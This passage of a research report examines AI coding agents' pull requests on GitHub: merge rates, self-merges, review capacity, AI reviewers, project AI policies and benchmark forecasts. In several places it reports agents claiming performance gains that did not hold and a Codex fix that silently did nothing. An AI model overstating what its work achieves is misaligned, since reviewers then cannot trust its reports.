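Developers merge their own unreviewed work too, though less often. Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same 280 projects, using at most the 200 most recent of each kind per project. Of the agents' pull requests, 9.6% were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the people's.

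Qi and colleagues found that, among merged performance fixes, the developer who ran the agent had done the merging for 81% of those from Codex, 84% from Claude Code and 95% from Cursor. Developers made 209 of these 306 self-merges within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no comment from any person.

One of these was a change to wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio in web pages. Codex was supposed to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The project's owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after it opened. The new code checks the audio against a saved copy but never saves one, so the check always fails and the program recomputes the data as before.

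Rejected pull requests are also a poor measure of failure. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 of them and sorted them by cause. In 228, no person had engaged with the pull request before it closed, and in 142, another pull request already did the same work. Only 133 closed because of the code, and in 99 of those the project's automatic checks had failed.

Faulty code accounts for more of the rejected bug fixes. Alam and colleagues examined 326 that projects had closed without merging:

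- 72 (22.1%) were unnecessary because another pull request had fixed the bug.
- 59 (18.1%) failed tests.
- 50 (15.3%) were wrong or incomplete.
- 30 (9.2%) closed automatically after a period of inactivity.
- 26 (8.0%) dealt with an issue that no longer mattered.
- 17 (5.2%) broke the build or failed when the project tried to deploy them.

The remaining 72 were closed for other reasons, such as an unfinished review. In total, 126 of the 326 (39%) had a technical fault. If that share holds for all 2,113 closed bug fixes, about 820 of them were faulty. Counting only those as failures would raise the success rate for bug fixes from 65% to about 87%.

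The 87% is too high, because some of the pull requests closed without comment must have been faulty, as were some of the merged ones. Still, it shows that the merge rate can be too low or too high. Duplicates and inactive pull requests lower it, while discarded attempts and self-merges raise it. AIDev gives some idea of how many duplicates and inactive pull requests there are, but no way to count the discarded attempts.

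### How much depends on the project

Merge rates may be a poor measure of an agent's ability, because they don't seem to depend mainly on the quality of the fix. Qi and colleagues compared merged and rejected performance fixes on the kind of inefficiency, the description, the tests and the measurements, and detected no difference. The only feature of the fix that consistently mattered was how much old code it removed. Deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within the same agent and the same project. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that rewrite existing code to fixes that add code on top of it.

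The agent's history in the project mattered much more. Projects accepted 31% to 37% of fixes from an agent with little or no history there, and 70% from an agent with a long one. The project's record with agents in general had an even larger effect. Acceptance was 33% in projects that had rejected most earlier agent pull requests and 84% in those that had merged nearly all of them.

Projects also merged a larger share of fixes from accounts with formal ties to them. They merged 77% of the fixes from owners' accounts, but three of the 48 from accounts with no connection to the project. An agent working through its own account has no connection to a project until the project first merges its work.

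This pattern has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for the forecast. Some projects may have high merge rates because good tests, clear instructions and familiar code help agents succeed. Others may have high rates because developers merge their own agents' output with little scrutiny. The data can't fully separate the two, but judging by the number of quick self-merges, the second probably explains a good part of the pattern.

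Russo split the variation in pull requests' outcomes into differences between projects and differences among pull requests in the same project. Differences between projects accounted for 27% of the variation in whether agents' pull requests were rejected, compared with 13% for people's. Russo also found that agents' pull requests come more often from a project's own members (owners or members started 44% of the agents' pull requests and wrote 28% of the people's), but this explained only about a tenth of the differences between projects in how often they reject agents' work.

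Merge rates from projects that use agents heavily therefore can't be applied to projects that don't. A forecast about most GitHub issues includes issues in projects where no agent has worked before. The closest figures for such projects are the 31% to 37% for agents with little or no record and the three out of 48 for unconnected accounts. But those figures partly reflect maintainers' distrust of strangers, which a person new to the project would face to some extent too. They also come from performance fixes by 2025 agents, so they are probably too low for agents of late 2026.

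### What happens after a merge

The strictest standard counts an issue as resolved only if nobody has to undo or repair the change after the merge. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts to check this because projects also undo changes when they redesign something. Reverts can also miss a faulty change, because it may go unnoticed for months and a developer may then repair it without reverting it.

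Running the merged code is a more direct test. Performance fixes suit this test because most claim a measurable result, and a project's ordinary tests can pass whether or not the program got faster. Qi and colleagues built the code before and after each of 30 merged fixes, then ran the same operation on both versions at three input sizes, 12 times each, in a controlled environment. A fix met their standard if it made the program at least 5% faster, by a statistically significant margin, and achieved any speedup claimed in the pull request.

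Of the 30 fixes, 18 met the standard. Three made the program faster but by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on the code before and after each fix. For 14 of the 30 fixes, the new version gave a different output for some input that the project's tests didn't cover. A performance fix shouldn't change the output, though some of these differences may be harmless.

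The sample is small, and Qi and colleagues chose only fixes that included a change to the tests and could run without a network or a database. If the 60% success rate held for all merged performance fixes, about 34% of the fixes that got a decision were both merged and effective (60% of the 57% that were merged).

They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement, using fewer repetitions and a looser standard. The claim held for six, held partly for four and failed for 13. The median speed-up was only 2%. One fix to Cal.com, a scheduling program, made a time-zone calculation 25% slower and returned only half of the available time slots for one zone. Maintainers were therefore mostly right to reject these fixes, though they gave no reason for 61% of all the rejections in the study.

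Reviewers rarely check such claims themselves. In another Cal.com pull request, Devin wrote that it had cut a calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test for this. One maintainer asked for a stricter limit in the test and another approved the change. They merged it 1.1 hours after it opened, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes include a request for a measurement.

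People also write performance fixes that don't work. Selakovic and Pradel (2016), cited by Qi and colleagues, studied 98 optimisations people had made to JavaScript programs and found that 16% slowed the program down on at least one JavaScript engine. But people seem to check their work a little more often than agents do. Peng and colleagues (2026), also cited there, found that 63.6% of 83 human performance pull requests described some check of the result, compared with 45.7% of 324 by agents.

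The 12 failures out of 30 can't be applied to agents' pull requests in general, because performance fixes are under 2% of those in AIDev's more popular projects and are harder to check than most work. A developer who merges an ordinary bug fix can often see whether the bug is gone. Cynthia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes and, according to Qi and colleagues, concluded that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the code that follows.

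### A study that would measure resolution directly

To measure directly how many issues agents can resolve, researchers would give an agent one attempt at each issue in a random sample, without human help, and have the projects' maintainers decide whether to merge the result. Every attempt would count, including those that end with no patch. This would avoid the three main problems with merge rates, which are that people can choose easy issues, discard failures and steer the agent.

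The details would affect the answer:

- The sample should consist of newly opened issues instead of a project's existing backlog. Old issues are often still open because they are hard, unclear or unwanted, so a sample of them would make agents look worse than they are on typical issues.
- Some issues are questions or duplicates that need no change to the code. An agent that correctly says so should get credit.
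- Maintainers should review the patches without knowing who wrote them, mixed with first drafts by people, since maintainers reject some human code too.
- Researchers should return after several months to see which of the merged changes somebody had to repair.

A sample of about 385 issues would be enough to estimate the share resolved to within five percentage points, but it would include too few multi-day issues to estimate their share that closely. If 2% of issues take that long, as in the invented backlog from the first section, the sample would contain about eight of them, and the estimate for those would have a margin of error of 35 points. Reducing that to ten points would take about 96 multi-day issues, which means screening around 4,800 issues.

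Maintainers would have to review fewer than 500 agent patches, which is manageable and not many more than METR's maintainers reviewed. But a random sample of GitHub issues would come from hundreds of projects, and each project would need a maintainer who knows the code and agrees to take part.

No published study seems to do all of this. The closest are METR's study, which had real maintainers and unaided attempts but used old benchmark issues, and the AIDev studies, which cover thousands of projects but only the attempts that people chose to submit.

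*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) comes closest to starting from the issue, relating the wording and content of GitHub issues to whether projects merged Copilot's pull requests for them. Issues about familiar kinds of task had a 7% higher chance of ending in a merge, and issues that suggested an approach without naming the exact place in the code had a 2% higher chance. These effects are small, perhaps because people had already picked issues they thought Copilot could handle. To find out how agents do on issues that people keep for themselves, researchers would have to assign those to agents too.

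## Whether review and project rules hold back what gets merged

A project merges only the changes that its maintainers have time to read and are willing to accept. Agents could therefore write mergeable fixes for most issues well before projects merge most of those fixes.

Suppose a project's maintainers can read 25 pull requests a week and agents send them 100. METR estimates that 58% of patches that passed the tests are good enough to merge, and at that rate the maintainers would merge 14 or 15 a week. If 90% were good enough, they would merge 22 or 23. However good the agents get, the maintainers can't merge more than 25 a week, and the unread queue grows by 75.

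Limited review time matters less when an agent fixes an issue that a developer would have fixed anyway, because there is still only one pull request to review and the developer has gained some time to review it. Review holds a project back mainly when agents produce many more changes than people used to.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The paper attributes roughly a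 1.5-fold rise to developers' own use of AI, and the rest to company-wide changes.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
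| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company kept up mostly by reading less. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with comments rose only about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without a comment. If reviewers were already commenting on as many as they could, requiring comments on 39% of pull requests would have limited the company to about 1.7 times its original volume instead of 3.1 times.

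Human review also remained slow. After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than others of the same size by the same author. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before the volume rose.

The drop in reading did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, which drifted from 91% to 85%, as essentially flat, but warn that it is not very informative once review has become lenient. Their data also leave out service failures and how hard the code is to maintain, so slower damage could have gone unnoticed.

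The researchers consider their results an upper bound on what a typical company would see, because the company they studied paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. AI adoption raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. Django and most other projects in SWE-bench were created long before 2022.

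Skipping review is common in public projects too. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that a person made with an agent received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects like these, the time it takes to read code doesn't limit how much gets merged.

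### From more code to more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how far AI's effect carries through the stages of making software. It tracks more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools, and compares them with similarly active developers in the same calendar weeks a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

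| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code is useless without extra human work, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily code can replace that work.

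In a simple version of their model, output is (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where x is the amount of code and h is the amount of human work that follows it. Both start at 1 and are equally important, and the exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the real ceiling could be higher or lower, but output would still have a ceiling if human work stayed fixed.

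The decline in the table doesn't show that review is the main obstacle. The largest fall, from 17.3 to 2.5, comes before a reviewer sees anything, and some of the extra lines may be wordy or discarded code. A backlog of unread pull requests would contribute to the fall from 2.5 to 1.3, but so would fixed release schedules, since a project that releases once a month can merge twice as many changes without releasing more often. Releases therefore probably grow more slowly than merges. The 30% figure suggests that more code doesn't bring proportionally more finished software, but it is probably a poor estimate of how many more issues projects resolve.

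### What projects allow

Some projects refuse agents' work whatever its quality. The open-source game engine Godot has one of the stricter policies, which Outlook Respawn's *Godot bans AI generated code with stricter contributor rules* (2026) dates to 30 June. In its statement, Godot (2026) calls review "the largest bottleneck in the engine right now" and sets out these rules:

- Contributors may not use autonomous agents, and Godot automatically bans those who do.
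- People must write the code. They may use AI for small jobs such as code completion, and have to disclose it.
- A person must review and approve every pull request.
- Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before adding a feature or substantially restructuring code.

Besides quality, Godot is concerned about its reviewers, who are mostly willing to do tedious work because their comments teach newcomers who may become maintainers. An agent doesn't learn from comments in that way. If agents make reviewing less rewarding, volunteers may do less of it as the number of pull requests grows, which would further limit what gets merged. The *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for Blender, the 3D graphics program, makes a similar point about the value of teaching new developers.

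Bans like Godot's are unusual. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 AI policies, 245 from a search of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% (42) forbid it. Even if all 42 bans came from the 2,000 popular projects, they would apply to about 2% of those projects, though the search would have missed rules kept outside a project's repository.

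The policies range from a complete ban to an open welcome for agents:

- Zig, a programming language, allows no AI-generated code or text at all.
- rust-analyzer, a tool for programmers who use Rust, permits AI but requires a person who understands the work.
- Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem to come from an agent alone, and closes them after three days unless a person responds.
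- Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, tells contributors that "AI PRs are first-class citizens here" and gives agents instructions for answering review comments.

Rules that require human involvement matter more than outright bans for forecasting when AI will resolve issues without human help. Hora and colleagues found that 67.3% of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and explaining the change. Under these policies, an agent would not be allowed to submit even a perfect patch alone. A developer who checks the patch and takes responsibility for it would satisfy most of the rules, so the rules slow merges more than they prevent them.

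The rules are also new and still changing. Russo found a stated policy on agents in force in only seven of 316 projects, using data from the first seven months of 2025. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files, of which projects created 84 in 2026 and have already revised about half. Some revisions tightened the rules, but 83% of the policies permit AI, compared with 78% in the researchers' smaller study a few months earlier. So there is no clear sign yet that projects are closing to agents.

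### How much automatic reviewers catch

If people can't read every change, an AI could read it instead. An automatic reviewer is an agent that gets a pull request and a copy of the project, looks through the surrounding code, and lists problems, usually the most serious first.

In October 2026 GitHub released ReviewBench, a benchmark for such reviewers. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* describes its 219 pull requests, which come from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. GitHub collected possible faults in them from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged the duplicates, and checked each one against the same criteria. The main measures are:

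- Precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that match known faults.
- Recall, the share of known faults that the reviewer finds.

If a pull request has ten known faults and a reviewer leaves eight comments, four of which match those faults, the reviewer's precision is 50% and its recall is 40%. A reviewer with low recall misses faults, and one with low precision wastes time it was meant to save. The list of known faults may be incomplete, so a second set of scores also credits other comments that an AI judge considers valid.

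GitHub used the benchmark to improve the cheaper version of Copilot code review by combining several independent reviews into one. In a test with users, recall rose 13.6% and the cost of a review fell 8%. These are relative gains, so readers can't tell from them what share of faults Copilot finds. GitHub both sells Copilot and runs the benchmark, although outsiders can inspect the test data and submit their own reviewers.

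*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find bugs in 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request has one bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them a reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug was merged. The agents weren't told that there was a bug. An agent succeeded if a panel of three language models judged that one of its first five comments identified the bug.

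| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The two models came out about five months apart. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average.

### Whether automatic review can remove the limit

There is a case that AI can take over code review. Human review is imperfect, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of a set of bugs that had all got past human reviewers. AI review also costs little compared with a developer's time, and the models are improving quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied has already replaced part of its human review with AI, and reverts have not become a larger share of its pull requests.

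The argument against relying on automatic review alone is that merging unread patches would still be too risky. METR estimated that 42 of every 100 patches that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge. If an automatic reviewer caught 71.9% of those and never rejected a good patch, 58 good patches and 12 bad ones would remain, so about one in six patches merged unread would be bad. To reduce that to one in 100, the reviewer would have to catch about 98.6% of the bad patches.

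Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the share of bugs missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1%. At that pace, it would reach 1.4% about two years after July 2026. This estimate rests on only two models, and the benchmark couldn't confirm such a low figure, since three of the 40 tasks the researchers checked by hand were invalid. Agents that write better patches would leave less for the reviewer to catch, so the wait would be shorter.

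Other results from the same benchmark suggest the wait could be longer for real issues. Agents' odds of catching a bug were about half as high in pull requests that fix bugs as in those that add features, and most SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes. Agents also did worse on large changes, which multi-day issues usually need. On 800 tasks from two very large private codebases, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to bugs that can't be seen in the changed lines alone. Part of the drop may also be because models had seen the public projects, and perhaps the later fixes, in training.

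People were also better than agents at noticing hard-to-maintain code, one of the reasons METR's maintainers rejected working patches. In some runs, the agents trusted misleading descriptions or comments in the code they were reviewing. This could be a bigger problem when an agent wrote both the code and the description, because a misunderstanding of the issue would probably appear in both.

Automatic review doesn't necessarily save human time either. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but no more serious ones, and finished no sooner. That study may predate the best current reviewers. Human review still helped on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where people and Opus 5 together caught 82.1% of the bugs, ten points more than Opus 5 alone.

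Whether a project can do without that improvement depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and who would have to fix it. A company can let AI approve low-risk changes to its own code and have its engineers fix what goes wrong. A volunteer maintainer who accepts a stranger's patch may have to look after it for years. So once AI can write mergeable fixes, companies and developers working on their own projects will probably merge them soon after, while established open-source projects will probably take longer. Where a rule like Godot's requires a person to approve every pull request, a better AI reviewer could shorten that person's work but not replace them.

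## How earlier forecasts turned out

Few people have published dated forecasts of how many agent-written fixes projects will merge. But forecasters have predicted agents' benchmark scores since 2024, and enough of the target dates have passed to check those predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, most forecasters expected high scores one to nine months before agents reached them. On a harder programming test, a panel of experts was far too pessimistic.

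Many of these forecasts come from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one estimate. Manifold lets its users bet, mostly with play money, and treats the price of a bet as a probability.

### Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified

Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened in August 2024, when GPT-4o's 33.2% was a strong score. The median answer from its 11 forecasters was 2 August 2025. According to Metaculus, models reached 75% on 12 June 2025, seven weeks earlier.

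The next milestone, a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, took longer than forecasters expected. In September 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) were predicting 7 January 2026. The first published score above 90% seems to be Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9%, which Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April, three months after the predicted date. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% two months earlier. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Claude Mythos system card preview* called the increase a "huge discontinuous jump" and hadn't been sure that such a score was possible.

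Scores then reached 95% sooner than expected. In December 2025, Manifold's market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* had five traders, who put the probability at 41% for 2026 and 55% for later years. By May 2026, it had eight traders and the probability for 2026 was 82%. In June, Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Agentpedia. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) also lists a 95% score for Fable 5 from vals.ai, an independent leaderboard. The market's rules accept a credible source, so it should settle on 2026.

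Several groups also forecast the best score at the end of 2025, which turned out to be 80.9%:

- In December 2024, five forecasters gave a median of 79.8% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*.
- The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, run by the publication AI Digest, had 421 respondents, whose median was 88%.
- In February 2025, ten members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team gave a median of 94.2% in their own Metaculus question.
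- That same month, 15 traders in a Manifold market gave 58% to a score of 85% or more, and 24% to the range that proved correct, 75% to 85%.

By October 2025, another Manifold market, with 51 traders, gave the correct range a 59% chance, but scores had only about two months left to rise.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey's respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people. To explain their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, some argued that its tasks suit reasoning models, or that AI companies train specifically for it. Others pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 72%, and that scores usually rise quickly from there before leveling off near 90%.

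Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and found it puzzling that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that flawed tasks were responsible, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed and because the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI's audit soon afterwards found that 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed. An agent that passes none of those can't score above 83.6%, and one that scores 88% must pass at least 22 of them. Part of the forecasters' error may therefore have been in judging the benchmark rather than the agents.

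Flawed tasks only briefly kept scores from rising. Fable 5 scored 95%, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. Memorized fixes could explain some of those passes, although Anthropic argues in the Mythos Preview system card that memorization doesn't explain that model's improvement.

The respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Even Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who came tenth of 413 in the survey, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that this was his worst question.

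### Predicting scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula instead of a poll. The method has two steps:

1. Predict how strong the best models will be on a future date. The measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line, so Elo = c × date + d.
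2. Convert the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b)).

The researchers chose a, b, c and d to fit past results. They tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six other benchmarks. The predictions for leading models were typically off by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Replacing Elo with a rating based on several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the scores needed for that rating weren't available for every leading model.

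The researchers made two forecasts for January 2026. They expected agents to score 54% to 55% in a simple harness with little tuning, and 85% to 87% in the best published harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, so they expected tuning to keep making a large difference.

The forecast for tuned agents was four to six points too high, and the other was about 22 points too low. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a comparison that gave every model the same harness, with only a command line. That score isn't exactly comparable with the forecast, because Pimpale and colleagues gave their agents two more tools but stopped them after 50 messages.

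The formula also shows how far ahead of the forecast the agents were. In it, an agent's odds of resolving a task (the share it resolves divided by the share it fails) grow by a constant factor each month. The forecast for the simple harness was 54% in January 2026 (odds of 1.17) and 90% in January 2028 (odds of 9), so the odds double about every eight months. At that rate, the forecast wouldn't have reached Opus 4.5's score of 76.8% (odds of 3.3) until about January 2027, roughly 14 months after the model came out in November 2025.

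Pimpale and colleagues expected tuning to add at least 30 points, but the two results differed by only about four. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their data came mostly from models built before companies began training them to reason at length. Newer models probably do much of what a tuned harness used to do.

The researchers also expected a tuned agent to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview did so about a month later than forecast.

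### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded their predictions

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the best coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

This seems to contradict Metaculus, which counted 75% as reached by 12 June. The two may have counted different kinds of runs. By then Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 80.2% with several attempts in parallel, but about 73% with a single attempt. If we count the higher score, the scenario's error falls from 10.5 points to about five.

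In early 2026, the group estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace across all of the scenario's measurable predictions, which also covered computing power and company revenue. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new figure leaves out the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the missed one for SWE-bench Verified, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in what the group graded.

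The group uses the grade to adjust its dates. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder, which could replace an AI company's human programmers, would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. These dates assume that the later milestones will be as late as the earlier ones were. The group's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so if governments slow it down, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

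### The expert panel on LiveCodeBench Pro

By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated the pace of progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards.

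The result comes from only 15 problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, so luck could explain the miss but probably doesn't. In an earlier paper, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, two of which test mathematics and general knowledge.

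### Which way the errors lean

The table lists these forecasts and their errors. For forecasts of a score, it also shows how much sooner or later agents reached that score than expected. The ranges cover the middle half of each Metaculus estimate and 95% of the paper's estimate.

| Forecaster | Question | Median or central forecast (range) | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 11 people, from August 2024 | Date of 75% on SWE-bench Verified | 2 August 2025 (19 March 2025 to 24 May 2026) | 12 June 2025 | agents 7 weeks earlier |
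| Metaculus, 15 people, from September 2024 | Date of 90% | 7 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 | agents 3 months later |
| Metaculus, 5 people, December 2024 | Best score by end of 2025 | 79.8% (74.5% to 85.4%) | 80.9% | 1 point too low |
| AI 2025 survey, 421 people, winter 2024–25 | Best score by end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high; agents 3 months later |
| Harvard students, 10 people, February 2025 | Best score by end of 2025 | 94.2% (90.5% to 96.9%) | 80.9% | 13 points too high; agents 5 months later |
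| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Tuned agents, January 2026 | 85% to 87% | 80.9% | 4 to 6 points too high; agents 3 months later |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Simple harness, January 2026 | 54% to 55% | 76.8% | 22 points too low; agents about a year earlier |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Date of 90%, tuned agents | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 7 April 2026 | agents a month later |
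| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Best score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high; agents 9 months later |
| Manifold, 5 traders, December 2025 | Year of 95% | 2027 | June 2026 | agents at least 6 months earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, late 2025 | Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | at least 19 points too low; agents about a year earlier |

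Agents met the forecasts later than expected in six of the 11 cases and earlier in four. The six aren't independent, because Mythos Preview's score in April 2026 was the first known result to meet five of them. If Anthropic had released the model three months sooner, most of the five would look accurate.

Who made the forecast seems to matter too. The groups that overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified were largely made up of people who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly. The institute's panel, which includes economists and policy researchers, underestimated it. Larger groups were not necessarily more accurate. The five forecasters on Metaculus in December 2024 came closest to the end-of-2025 score, though with so few people that could easily be luck.

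Nearly all of these forecasts looked less than a year and a half ahead, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a forecast for 2028 or 2029 will be. The only one that looked five years ahead, the panel's 33% by 2030, was the furthest off.

### Forecasts that outlast their benchmark

Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027* (2025) is still open. In May 2026 its 15 traders gave 44% to a score of 90% or more, 39% to a score in the 80s and 10% to one in the 70s. One trader had objected that scores were rising too slowly for such high results, since GPT-5.4 had gained only about two points on GPT-5.2 in three months. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported a score of 80.3%, a larger gain than the earlier small ones had suggested.

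The odds date from before OpenAI audited the benchmark in July. A score of 90% means passing 658 of the 731 tasks. By OpenAI's count, a good fix would fail the tests on 170 to 180 of the tasks, so an agent would have to pass about 100 of those as well. Fable 5's result on SWE-bench Verified suggests this is possible, but reaching 90% wouldn't show that the agent can resolve 90% of fairly tested issues. The market will use Scale AI's own leaderboard, so a score a company claims won't count unless it appears there.

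Once people stop trusting a benchmark, forecasts about it get harder to check. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, so if one of its models passed 90% before Mythos Preview did, the public record wouldn't show it. Epoch AI's independent tests cover only 484 of the 500 tasks, and a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026 makes its older and newer scores hard to compare.

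Some forecasts can't be checked. The median forecast in the AI 2025 survey was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

For 2026, the survey's organisers changed their software question to how quickly METR's time horizon will double, as Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* shows. The new question avoids the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but METR's tasks are nearly too easy for the best models.

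### Judging whether agents can build small features

One Manifold market, *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, did concern real work. James Grugett, a programmer who had worked on the site, wanted to write about a paragraph on a change and have an agent open a pull request that he could merge after a few comments. The whole process had to take under 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably". When he opened the market, his own attempt with an agent had just failed.

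The market attracted 334 traders, and Grugett resolved it as "yes" in July 2025. To decide, he asked Claude Code to build one small feature, a new agent template for his start-up Codebuff's software, and it succeeded. He wrote that agents consistently managed small features with one or two rounds of human feedback, but that their code was often wordier than an expert's and sometimes duplicated existing code. They usually failed at larger tasks that needed substantial design.

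One trader objected that a template was more like a snippet of code than a feature. Grugett replied that he could see the case for either answer but thought "yes" was better. He pointed to a change an agent had made to nine files, about 200 lines, to let moderators delete spam comments. The person who posted that example worked at Manifold and was the largest holder of "yes" bets. Another trader had already asked that he not be the judge.

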